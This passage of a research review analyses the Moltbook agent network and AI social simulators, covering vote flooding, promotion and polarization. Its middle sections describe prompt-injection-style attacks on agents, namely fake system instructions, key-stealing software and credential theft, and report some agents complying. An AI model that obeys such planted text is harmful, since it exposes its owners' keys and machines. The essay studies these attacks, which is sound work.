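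Requests like these can be classified under an unexpected topic. Li and colleagues' example of agents assisting people is an agent that asked for upvotes so that fees from a token called $CUPIDO could buy its human a girlfriend.

The most misleading slogans came from accounts trading upvotes, which earn karma. On 31 January, two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 5,295 posts reading "Karma for Karma", "AI Agents United" and "No more humans". *When Agents Talk* dates 4,999 of them to a single minute, 16:06 UTC, and says one operator probably ran both accounts. A count of topics would record these bids for upvotes as thousands of calls for agents to unite against humans. Zhang and colleagues found 646 anti-human posts on the whole site, about an eighth of the number in this campaign, so either their archive or their keywords must have missed most of it.

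The same two accounts published another 1,884 posts that day with the greeting "Hello all! happy to be here". These posts also contained fake system instructions to upvote and follow. In a list of topics, they would probably appear as friendly introductions.

### The flood of 5 February

On 5 February, four accounts wrote more than 118,000 comments, an average of more than one per second. Li found that they had written 131,399 of the 405,707 comments collected up to that date, or 32.4%. Of their comments with a usable timestamp, 99.8% were dated 5 February. Three of the four accounts also wrote posts among the four highest-scoring on the site, according to Zhang and colleagues.

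| Account | Comments | Share of Li's comments | Top-scoring post | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnronEnjoyer | 46,074 | 11.4% | "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" | 719,000 |
| WinWard | 40,219 | 9.9% | | |
| MilkMan | 30,970 | 7.6% | "Path to Autonomy" (title in Chinese) | 585,886 |
| SlimeZone | 14,136 | 3.5% | "Awakening to Autonomy" | 730,708 |

Li concludes that one person controlled all four, based mainly on the timing of their comments. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three quarters of the gaps were under a minute.

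The four accounts commented close together, and unrelated scripts watching the same list of new posts are a possible but less likely explanation. The accounts reached a post about 12 minutes after it appeared, on average, and unrelated scripts with that sort of delay would usually comment minutes apart. The accounts also started and stopped on the same day. The timing evidence is limited because only 877 posts had comments from more than one of them.

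The three mass commenters also each published an appeal for AI autonomy that received over half a million upvotes, which would be quite a coincidence if they were unrelated. The flaw in Moltbook's voting system would have let one agent cast many of those votes. The appeals and their upvotes were therefore probably the work of one operator, or of a few working together, rather than a popular liberation movement.

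Comments from different accounts in the group of four were about as similar to each other (average similarity 0.160) as comments from the same account (0.157). If four people had written four different prompts, comments from the same account should be more alike. The result fits one script that wrote varied comments and distributed them among four names, though four scripts using the same model might also produce it. Li mentions that the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which had an average similarity of 0.258 within each account. This seems to count against a single operator, but one script could have written varied comments.

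The 32.4% is a share of the comments Li collected, not of all comments on the site. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* counts 4.4 million comments on 5 February alone, more than ten times as many as Li had collected by then, so the four accounts' true share could be much lower or higher. Many comments in Li's data have no author's name, and the four accounts wrote nearly half of those that do.

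Suppose 100 agents publish one post each and write 200 comments to one another, forming 200 ties, of which 20 are returned. Four scripted accounts then comment once on every post.

| Measure | Before the flood | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post | 2 | 6 |
| Share of comments by the four accounts | 0% | 67% |
| Steps between any two of the 100 agents | Varies | At most 2 |
| Reciprocity | 10% | 3.3% |

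The site now seems busier and more closely connected, although the 100 agents have not changed their behaviour. If a researcher links accounts that comment on the same posts, the four scripts also become the most closely linked group, with 100 posts in common.

In the real data, Li recalculated reciprocity without the four accounts and got essentially the same result. Reciprocity was only about 1% in that dataset, so it could not fall much further, and a hundred comments from one agent on another's posts still count as only one tie. Comment totals are much more sensitive to flooding. In the data for *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 0.16% of posts hold 52.8% of all comments, mostly short stock replies from a handful of accounts.

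After 5 February, the four accounts almost disappeared from Li's data. Other accounts flooded the site on a smaller scale. One of them, ClaudeOpenBot, wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

### How common promotion and manipulation were

Li used a language model to identify promotional posts, meaning posts containing marketing, cryptocurrency content or bids for engagement. These made up 13% of posts on 27 and 28 January, 21% on 31 January and 28% after the site restarted on 3 February. The first figure is nearly useless because it represents about six posts, as Holtz counted only 45 on those two days. Li's comparison of all posts before the shutdown with those from 3 to 5 February is more reliable, and shows a rise from 20.1% to 28.0%.

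Li's explanation is that owners with something to sell were the quickest to reconnect their agents after the shutdown. That is plausible, but token minting was also growing quickly in those weeks and could have raised the share by itself.

*When Agents Talk* looked at manipulation more broadly, in 228,684 posts up to 13 February. A language model classified 18.28% of the posts as harmful, including 12.88% as manipulative, 3.7% as toxic and 1.48% as malicious. The researchers warn that the manipulative category may include harmless posts. The two campaigns by Hackerclaw and thehackerman produced 7,179 posts. If the classifier marked all of these as harmful, two accounts posting on a single day wrote about a sixth of all the harmful posts in the study.

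The researchers sorted the malicious posts into 74 classes, including password theft, hidden commands and scams. One post offered agents free access to a Claude model through a stranger's server, which could have read everything they sent. Another explained how to become a citizen of "MoltGov" in three minutes. The software it told agents to install stole their keys and added their computers to a botnet, a network of machines under someone else's control. An observer might well have mistaken MoltGov for one of the governments that agents were founding.

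Some classes came from very few accounts. Two accounts posted everything in the largest, a trading-signal scam. The class of cryptocurrency scam links had 112 accounts and, going by its share of the total, about 112 posts. These could be the work of 112 separate scammers, or of one scammer who used a new account for each post.

### Whether other agents took it up

In Li's data, 21.8% of posts and 27.8% of direct comments were strongly promotional, but only 7.2% of replies to comments were. Advertisers apparently left messages under other agents' posts, where many readers would see them, and the agents that replied seldom repeated the advertisement. This is weak evidence that agents rejected the promotion, because few threads in the dataset included replies to comments, and the figures cover all threads, not just those that began with an advertisement.

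Token commands are lines of code that offer little to discuss, and most went unanswered. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that 8.2% of them received a comment, compared with 61.3% of ordinary posts.

Agents that began minting after writing ordinary posts are better evidence of copying, but there were only 2,580 of them, about 4% of all agents that wrote ordinary posts. Even these may not have copied other agents, because their owners could have heard about free tokens and told them to collect some. Among agents that did both for at least a week, 59% moved towards ordinary posts over time and 19% towards token commands. Minting therefore seems to have spread mainly through new accounts created or configured for it, and hardly at all by persuasion.

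Zhang and colleagues report that posts about cryptocurrency had 64% lower scores than others but 35% more comments, which they attribute partly to bots. The comparison is unreliable because their search for cryptocurrency posts matched 55.5% of all posts, largely by including "molt", which is part of the site's name. The four highest-scoring posts also distort the average scores. If none of them matched the search, leaving them out would reduce the gap in scores from 64% to about 33%.

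The same researchers classified replies to posts they considered attacks, such as attempts to manipulate other agents. They found that 4.9% of the replies complied and 7.5% warned or objected. The true rate of compliance is probably higher, because an agent can upvote a post or send money as instructed without replying.

Political persuasion followed a similar pattern. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify 673,127 posts, and two experts who checked a sample largely agreed with its labels. The paper defined propaganda as a deliberate attempt to steer opinion or behaviour with rhetorical techniques. Political propaganda made up 1% of posts. Only 1,402 of the 93,714 agents wrote any, and 50 of them wrote 49% of it.

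Political propaganda made up every post in the small forum m/pioneers, and 82% and 76% of posts in two other small forums, m/26elections and m/themoltariat. Of the agents that posted propaganda, 83% did so in only one forum. These forums may not be political camps, since a single persistent account can fill a small forum, and Jose and colleagues did not examine who replied to whom. About a fifth of the agents that repeatedly posted propaganda in a single forum mostly restated the same narrative.

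Other agents rarely joined in. Of the comments under political propaganda, 69% were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6% were political propaganda, compared with 2.1% under ordinary posts. This difference may reflect a little amplification, although comments on a political post are more likely to be political anyway. Propaganda of any kind made up 22% of comments under propaganda posts and 19% under other posts. Because these shares are so close, accounts probably left most of these comments wherever they happened to be commenting, rather than in response to propaganda.

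## Shared base models and the limits of difference between agents

Agents on Moltbook rarely took up each other's slogans, propaganda or token commands, possibly because they were too alike to take sides. Many share a base model, and copies that read the same text tend to respond similarly. If a hundred identical agents read a post saying that agents should delete their logs, most will probably lean the same way, and the few that don't may join the majority the next day. For lasting camps to form, something has to keep some agents different from the rest, which could be their prompts (including persona files), their memories, or a different base model.

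Researchers call a population of agents that share a base model a monoculture. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists "monoculture collapse", in which agents that lack diversity make the same errors, as one of the ways groups of agents can fail. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that language models act like an "average persona". In one experiment, GPT-4 and people both favoured the numbers 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 chose other numbers much less often than people did. If opinions follow the same pattern, the minority views from which factions are likely to start will mostly disappear.

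Copies of one model can still disagree if people give them different characters. Chirper's agents were divided in their views of humans even while most of them ran on GPT-3.5, and their backstories predicted their stances well. This fits the idea that division has to come from outside the model.

### Agreement without communication

Similarity could also help agents coordinate. Two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place may both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it. Copies of a model should be good at coordinating this way, since they tend to give the same answer anyway.

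Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 301 people and 16 language models in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, under three instructions. The participants could not communicate with each other. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
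|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Models told to match answers switched to more obvious ones. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when any number would do, and 78.8% when they had to match.

If nearly all the matches came from one favourite answer, a 72% match rate would mean that about 85% of copies chose it (0.85² ≈ 0.72). On the same assumption, about 56% of people would choose the most popular human answer. So if a hundred copies of a model had to pick a meeting place without communicating, roughly 85 could choose the same one.

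That would be joint action by nearly the whole population, but a faction needs outsiders. If the hundred agents had to split into two teams without communicating, they would probably do worse than people. Gemma 3 27B, the most extreme model in the experiment, matched its own copies 93% of the time even when told to differ. The two arguments are therefore compatible, because similarity can help agents act together while making it harder for them to form factions.

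Agents on Moltbook probably match less often than this, because they have different persona files and see different posts. Ballestero and colleagues found that giving models personas lowered agreement. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on similar questions. Models from the same family coordinated better than models from different families, but people clearly beat the models on one of the two sets of questions, where the obvious answer often depended on cultural knowledge.

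### Which models the agents ran on

Nobody outside Moltbook can look up which model an agent uses. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that an agent can run on several models and that its configuration files stay on its owner's machine.

The best available count comes from *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026), in which Lin, Chang and colleagues searched 22,250 introductory posts by 10,465 agents for model names.

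| Label | Agents |
|---|---|
| Claude | 1,014 |
| Gemini | 82 |
| MiniMax | 63 |
| Llama | 62 |
| GPT | 35 |
| Grok, Qwen or Mistral | 34 |
| OpenClaw, with no model identified | 2,359 |
| Unknown | 6,696 |

Claude accounts for 79% of the 1,290 agents matched to a model, but only 12% of the agents that introduced themselves were matched. The search terms included "Opus", "Sonnet" and "Haiku", which are names of Claude models but also ordinary words, so an agent that introduced itself with a haiku might count as Claude. Claude was probably the most common model on the site in its early weeks, but its true share could be well above or below 79%.

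In the summer of 2023, Chirper went from mostly one model to a changing pool of models, which allows a rough before-and-after test of whether differences between models drive agents into groups. Its agents had already clustered by language in the first month, so clusters don't require a mix of models. After the switch, the agents' preference for following accounts with similarly gendered language weakened and briefly reversed before returning. This preference should have grown stronger if different models drove agents into groups, although Chirper may have changed in other ways during those months.

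### How alike different models are

A population of agents running on many models may still be less varied than it looks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair.

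When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote some version of "time is a river", and a smaller group of answers compared time to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues call this an "artificial hivemind" and warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

The scores are hard to interpret because all the answers respond to the same request. Two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other even if they make different points. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison and finds that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas in response to the same request also score above 0.8. It also finds many less common metaphors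 for time besides the river, shows that better prompts make answers more varied, and leaves open whether the hivemind is real.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare. For factions, the relevant questions would be ones that divide people, and we can learn little about those from how much models agree on metaphors about time.

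Models also differ in style. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran agents with Moltbook personas on five models and trained a classifier on the words the agents used. It identified which model wrote a post or comment 92% of the time, and which of the 43 personas it came from 33% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b often used phrases like "audit trail", while GLM-4 often wrote that something "resonates deeply". An observer could mistake such differences for signs of separate communities.

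### Whether agents changed after meeting each other

Agents that start out alike could still grow apart through their experiences on the site. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such changes on Moltbook. They define socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond what its own drift or outside events would produce. After removing posts repeated more than 1,000 times, they had 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments from the site's launch to 8 February 2026.

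They first compared the meaning of posts across the whole site, both individually and as daily averages. After the first few days, the average hardly changed, but individual posts remained quite different from each other. A site where half the posts are always about software and half about consciousness would show the same pattern. Phrases also kept entering and leaving use.

The researchers compared each post with the ten most similar posts from the same day to see whether groups of similar posts were becoming tighter. Similarity rose for about three days and then levelled off. Some of the early rise would have happened anyway, because a post has closer matches when there are more posts to compare it with.

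They then compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts, for agents with at least ten posts. Most agents changed little, and the most active changed least. Part of the difference between more and less active agents is statistical, since averages over more posts are more stable. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

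This rules out a general trend towards one norm, but not a split. If half the agents moved towards one position and half towards its opposite, their movements would cancel out in the average. Tighter clusters would be a better sign of a split, and the researchers found none after the first days. But measures like theirs mainly capture subject matter, so "agents should delete their logs" and "agents should keep their logs" would probably score as very similar.

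#### Votes and comments

Li, Li and Zhou also tested whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of ten, picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in a block, and checked whether the next block was closer to the former and further from the latter:

net progress = change in distance from low-scoring posts − change in distance from high-scoring posts

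If an agent's distance from its popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and its distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.35, its net progress is 0.05 − (−0.10) = 0.15. The agents' actual net progress values centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

Agents did not move towards what had earned them votes. However, votes on Moltbook were easy to fake, so agents may have ignored them only because they carried little information. The result is compatible with *MoltNet*'s finding that agents strayed further from their personas after a popular post, since popularity could change an agent's behaviour without making it repeat what had been popular.

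To test whether commenting on another agent's post influenced an agent, the researchers compared the 20 posts it wrote before the comment with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were, and random posts from the same day gave nearly the same result.

This is fairly good evidence that single encounters had little effect, but it comes from unusually prolific agents. A full comparison needs 40 posts by one agent within 12 days, while the average agent that posted wrote about seven. Such prolific accounts are more likely to be scripts. EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, two of the accounts behind the flood of 5 February, wrote 18% of all the comments in the dataset. A test of single comments could also miss the effect of reading similar posts repeatedly.

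#### Questions about influential accounts

Finally, the researchers looked for leaders by ranking each day's agents with PageRank, which gives an account a high score if other high-scoring accounts comment on its posts. The top accounts' share of influence fell sharply after the first few days, and different accounts led on different days.

Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts, or to make general recommendations. Only 15 received any comments. Five of those had comments that named a user or a post, but the references were valid on only one, and the recommendations there differed. They conclude that the agents had no shared social memory, meaning no common knowledge of who and what mattered on the site.

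This conclusion is tentative because there were so few answers. Agents usually see only recent posts, so they may not have noticed the questions, and the researchers did not ask the same questions on a new human forum. Still, even the best-known agents seem to have had little lasting presence. Eudaemon_0, which had campaigned for encrypted messaging, received more comments than any other agent, but agents did not come to agree on it when asked who was influential.

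The researchers call this "interaction without influence" and suggest that how an agent behaves over time depends on its base model or initial prompt. That is plausible, but they didn't know the base models or initial prompts of the agents they studied. Their results show that agents mostly kept their habits, but not that a shared base model was the reason.

### Memory, strangers and stakes

An agent's memory could explain the same results. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) points out that OpenClaw agents have memory files that last between sessions. But these files usually don't contain everything an agent has read, so it may not know that it argued last week with the agent it is now replying to.

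Lin and colleagues looked for the effect of memory in how words changed meaning. They represented each word by the words that appeared near it in a given week and measured how much that representation changed by the next week. Words changed about twice as much on Moltbook as on Reddit. "Crustafarian", which at least 521 agents used, shifted from contexts like those of "tenets" to contexts like those of "scripture" and "taoism".

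The researchers also measured whether words that moved a lot in one week moved a lot in the next. The average correlation was 0.167 on Moltbook and 0.313 on Reddit. Their explanation for the difference is that conversations on Moltbook don't retrain the agents' models. But the correlation for a new subreddit, r/vibecoding, was only 0.082 in its first eight weeks, and when they shortened a longer Reddit series to Moltbook's length, its correlation fell to 0.021. Moltbook's low figure may therefore be due to the site being new and the data covering a short period.

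Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, in which messages spread mainly through persona files, provide better evidence for memory. Agents can carry a position into later sessions if the software keeps including it in their input.

The feed may matter as much. If 10,000 agents each post once a day, an agent that wakes every half hour and comments on three new posts at random will comment on 144 of the 10,000 each day, so it will answer any particular agent about once every 70 days. Even an agent with a perfect memory would have few relationships to remember. Chirper's feed included posts from followed accounts and searches, and its agents did form clusters and follow each other back, which fits this explanation. But the two sites also differed in their models and instructions.

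Agents also had little to gain from belonging to a group. Ballestero and colleagues changed how often copies of a model agreed just by telling them what would earn a reward, so agents can respond to incentives. Li, Li and Zhou regard token minting on Moltbook as coordination that appeared quickly once there was an incentive. However, minting seems to have spread mainly through accounts that people had set up for it, so it is better evidence about what motivates operators than about what motivates agents.

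### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Data from Moltbook alone can't show how much shared base models limit the differences between agents, because its agents also have limited memories, meet mostly strangers and gain little from loyalty. Researchers would need to run copies of the platform with the same personas and change one factor at a time.

| Possible reason for the lack of camps | What to change | Result that would support it |
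|---|---|---|
| Too few base models | Use several models instead of one | Camps form, mostly along model lines |
| Short memory | Show agents a record of past encounters at every visit | The same agents stay together from week to week |
| A feed of strangers | Show agents more posts by accounts they have answered before | Ties become denser and more often mutual |
| No stake | Reward agents when their group does well | Members support each other against outsiders |

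Some changes might work only in combination, since a record of past encounters is of little use to an agent that never meets the same agent twice. Each version would also need several runs, because the agents in a network affect each other, so even a run with a thousand agents gives only one independent result.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let small groups of agents, usually three, talk freely for 200 to 1,000 rounds. The agents kept using new words but stayed closer to their original subjects than people do in Reddit discussions. Neither mixing models from different families nor removing long-term memory reliably widened the range of meaning. A single agent talking to itself showed similar narrowing, so the effect doesn't require agents to influence each other.

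DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna became more collectivist in their language, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 became more individualist. Agents built on different models could therefore have something to disagree about. But Kong and colleagues did not test whether agents took sides, which would be difficult in a group of three.

Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation was closer to a social network. They ran 214 networks of 20 to 40 agents on two to four models, and rotated the models among the personas to separate the effects of model and persona. Agents running on gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments, while those on Magistral-Small received less than their share.

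| Models in the network | Variation in comments per post explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the base model matters more as a network becomes more varied. The choice of models probably explains part of the increase, because every four-model network included both gpt-oss, the most popular model, and Magistral, the least popular, while only one of the ten possible pairs does. The relative influence of model and persona also depends on how much the personas differ. In Wilson and colleagues' field study, which used deliberately extreme persona files, persona changed the length of agents' posts far more than the model did.

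Agents in the simulation did not form groups by model. Those running on gpt-oss commented on each other's posts 44% more than chance would predict, but agents on other models also favoured gpt-oss posts, by 27% to 55%. Agents running on Magistral commented on each other's posts 15% less than chance would predict. The agents seem to have shared a preference for gpt-oss's style. The experiment had no single-model networks for comparison, and it did not measure whether agents held opposing positions.

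## Polarization and echo chambers in research simulators

Roytburg and Ippolito could separate the effects of model and persona because they ran their own network. An observer who sees a group form on Moltbook can rarely tell why, because persona files and base models are private. The builder of a simulator chooses the personas, the feed and the model, and can rerun the same population with only one of them changed. If, over several runs, like-minded agents cluster in one version but not the other, the change is very likely the cause.

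### Five hundred agents with survey personas

Larooij and Törnberg built a small Twitter-like platform for *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), with 500 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They drew the agents' age, gender, income, education, religion, party and interests from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. A model then used these facts to write each agent's biography, which other agents could see as a profile.

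A run lasted 10,000 steps, or 20 per agent on average. At each step the program picked a random agent, which could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something or follow another account. The agent's timeline held five posts from accounts it followed and five from accounts it didn't follow, with heavily reposted posts more likely to appear.

The agents sorted themselves by party. The researchers measured this with the E–I index, which compares ties between parties (external) with ties inside them (internal):

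E–I index = (external − internal) / (external + internal)

The average over five runs was −0.84, which means 8 in 100 follows crossed party lines. With two parties of equal size, random following would give about 50 in 100.

Attention was also very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same number of followers and close to 1 if a single account has them all, was 0.83. About a tenth of the agents had 75% to 80% of the followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and 0.01 in one of the five runs. A correlation of 0.11 means that partisanship explained about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

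Half of each timeline favoured posts with many reposts, which is a simple recommendation algorithm, so Larooij and Törnberg aren't quite right to stress that these patterns arose without one. One of the six changes they tried is a better test of that claim.

### Six changes to the platform

The researchers made each change more extreme than a real company would, to find the largest effect the change could have. The table gives averages over five runs.

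| Version | Most followers | Most reposts | Separation of the parties | Advantage of partisan accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 203 | 243 | −0.84 | Weak |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | 57 | Not reduced | Stronger |
| Heavily reposted posts less visible | 132 | 121 | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change | Little change |
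| More posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | −0.74 | Much weaker |
| No follower or repost counts | 190 | 169 | Little change | Little change |
| No biographies when choosing whom to follow | 192 | 200 | Little change | Little change |

When strangers' posts were shown in chronological order instead of being ranked by popularity, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, but the parties stayed as separate as before. So the ranking produced much of the inequality but wasn't needed for the camps to form. The chronological feed also strengthened the link between partisanship and attention, perhaps because extreme posts stand out more in an unranked feed.

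Showing agents more posts from the other party did little, because they kept engaging with posts from their own. Favouring posts that scored high on empathy and reasoning raised the share of follows across party lines from 8% to 13%. That was the largest improvement, but one of the five runs of the original platform did as well, with an index of −0.74, so part of the improvement may be chance. Favouring these posts also concentrated attention on the few with high scores.

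Agents followed and reposted somewhat more without follower and repost counts. They had often mentioned follower counts when explaining whom they followed, so the counts had apparently discouraged them from following less popular accounts.

Larooij and Törnberg think the underlying cause is a loop between reposting and following. For example, a Democratic agent might follow another Democrat, who reposts an angry attack on Republicans. The first agent sees the post, follows its author, and then sees more posts of the same kind. This is plausible, but none of the six versions removed reposting, so the experiment did not test it.

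Changes to a feed can have larger effects on what agents read. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested three ways of getting 13,835 agents to engage with verified news. All three increased engagement, and moving the news to the top of the feed increased it most. The researchers compared one of the three, adding more news, with a similar experiment on people and found an effect in the same direction. They did not measure whether the agents formed camps.

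### Whether the personas put the camps in

The main objection to Larooij and Törnberg's result is that the researchers assigned the agents to political camps from the start. An agent told that it is a Republican may choose to follow other Republicans simply because its training data describes Republicans as doing so. The simulation would then reveal a stereotype in the model and provide little evidence about how platforms divide people.

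*LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) provides strong evidence for this. The researchers described 50 imaginary people by gender, age, race, religion and party, in proportions based on the US population. They told a model that it was one of these people, asked which of the others it would befriend, and repeated this for all 50. The model received only the descriptions in one version and also the friendships formed so far in another, with no posts or feed in either.

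With GPT-3.5 Turbo, friendships between members of different parties were 82% rarer than chance in the first version and 66% rarer in the second. An earlier study that Chang and colleagues cite found that such ties were 47% rarer than chance on Twitter. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no friendships across party lines, and their networks split in two. All six models the researchers tested sorted people by party more than by anything else.

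The researchers also tested whether party was a proxy for race or religion by shuffling the descriptions so that party no longer correlated with either. Party still mattered most. It appeared in 86.7% of the reasons the model gave for its choices, and religion appeared in 43.0%. A model's stated reasons can be wrong, but these agree with its choices. The models seemed to underestimate how much people sort by race and religion, so the exaggeration is specific to politics.

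In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, 8% of follows crossed party lines. If the parties were about equal in size, that is 84% fewer than expected by chance, close to the 82% that Chang and colleagues found without any platform. The two studies used different models, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that the agents' choices of whom to follow could have produced the camps on their own, without the loop of reposts.

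Larooij and Törnberg concede that their agents are black boxes that may have built-in biases, and they call their findings a starting point. They say they wanted the simplest platform that reproduces well-known patterns, so that they could look for causes, rather than an exact match to real networks. They also got the same general results with Llama and DeepSeek models as with GPT-4o mini. But Chang and colleagues found the same exaggeration in models from three companies, so agreement between models does not rule it out. In the title of a 2026 review, listed by the University of Amsterdam, Larooij and Törnberg call validation "the central challenge" for such simulations.

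The objection is most damaging when the agents are supposed to represent people, because exaggerated party loyalty is then an error. In research on agents themselves, the exaggeration is a finding, because it means that agents with assigned parties will separate even more sharply than people do. This finding does not show whether agents would form camps if nobody had given them a side.

### Runs without party labels

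The version without biographies is only a partial test. Agents no longer had access to one another's profiles when deciding whom to follow, but they still had access to their own party affiliation and to posts written by partisan characters.

Chang and colleagues also removed every demographic label, leaving only a list of each person's interests. All kinds of sorting became weaker, but political sorting was still by far the strongest. However, the lists still revealed party affiliation, because a model had written them after reading the full descriptions. It listed "social justice" for 62.5% of the Democrats and 0.2% of the Republicans, and "conservative politics" for 41.6% of the Republicans and none of the Democrats.

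Gu, Luo and colleagues, in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (2026), gave each agent a score for its view of COVID-19 vaccines, from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), with most starting near 0. At each step, an agent read some posts, wrote one of its own, and sometimes replaced one of the accounts it followed. Agents running on ChatGPT split into opposing clusters, while those running on Gemini drifted towards agreement that vaccines are good.

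This is the clearest case of camps forming among agents without assigned parties, although a few agents had extreme views from the beginning. The base model also mattered a great deal. Gemini often wrote neutral or favourable posts even when told to oppose vaccines, so its agents could hardly have formed an opposition. The researchers describe the runs as a feasibility test, and the models' training data contains a great deal of human conflict over vaccines.

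In some other experiments, agents moved towards agreement. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites work by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. By contrast, it also cites an experiment by Piao and colleagues in which thousands of agents formed their own network and became polarized. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes debates in which deliberately uniform agents moved towards agreement. This fits the idea that copies of one model will converge in their opinions unless something prevents it.

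Agents don't always keep to the views their personas assign them. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), when Republican agents debated illegal immigration without a neutral agent, one of them typically ignored its persona and argued against the others, and its answers drifted towards the centre. Adding a neutral agent brought the Republicans back to their expected positions and intensified their attitudes.

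Even the layout of a persona can change a simulation's result. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents fixed opinions and let them reply to and repost one another for 15 rounds. They then rewrote the personas in prose instead of bullet points. With GPT-5.2, this changed the network's assortativity (the excess of same-side ties over chance) by 0.194, which is more than the total assortativity of 0.13 that Hashemi and Macy measured on Chirper. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the change was 0.002. Varying the number of recommended posts changed assortativity by at most 0.015. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that starting a similar simulation with slightly more like-minded ties could shift it from mostly mixed contact to an echo chamber.

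### Opinions and ties that change together

After the vaccine test, Gu and colleagues replaced the invented opinions with real posts. They took about 1,000 active users from each of three datasets, two from Twitter (on COVID-19 vaccines and the war in Ukraine) and one from Bluesky (on the 2024 US election). They ran a 2,000-step simulation five times with each of five models and compared the resulting networks with the real ones.

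The models usually matched the data more closely than a conventional simulation, in which an equation moves each user's opinion towards those of its neighbours. On the vaccine data, the equation's error in modularity (how strongly a network divides into groups) was 0.064, compared with 0.026 for the best model. The equation did better on some measures for Bluesky, including how much users with similar opinions were connected to each other.

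Models were much worse at predicting how people would change their minds. Among users who changed their stance, the models predicted the new stance correctly 34% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. These simulations can therefore reproduce the shape of a divided network without capturing why a particular person switches sides.

Changing which accounts the platform suggested had modest effects. Modularity ended at 0.689 when the suggestions were random and 0.745 when the platform suggested the accounts with the most similar posts. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes an earlier simulator in which showing agents like-minded accounts also increased polarization.

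Gu and colleagues report that suggesting friends of friends increased polarization the most, but this depends on an odd definition. They measure polarization as the difference between the share of posts in favour and the share against. If half the posts support vaccines and half oppose them, the score is 0 despite the division, and if all the posts agree, it is 1. So friend-of-friend suggestions made one side more dominant, which is almost the opposite of creating two camps.

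The models also differed in which accounts they chose to follow. Given identical situations, two models chose the same account to unfollow 58% to 74% of the time, but the same account to follow only 44% to 55% of the time. Random choice among five candidates would produce 20% agreement. Agents on different models therefore share some preferences, but a mixed population might form quite different groups from one that runs on a single model.

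### Favouring allies

Dense ties and opposing opinions are two of the four tests of a faction. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025) tested whether agents also favour those who agree with them. It repeated, with agents, a 1966 experiment in which a participant discussed a topic with four people and then chose two of them for coffee or as future co-workers. One of the four shared the participant's race and opinion, one shared only their race, one shared only their opinion, and one shared neither.

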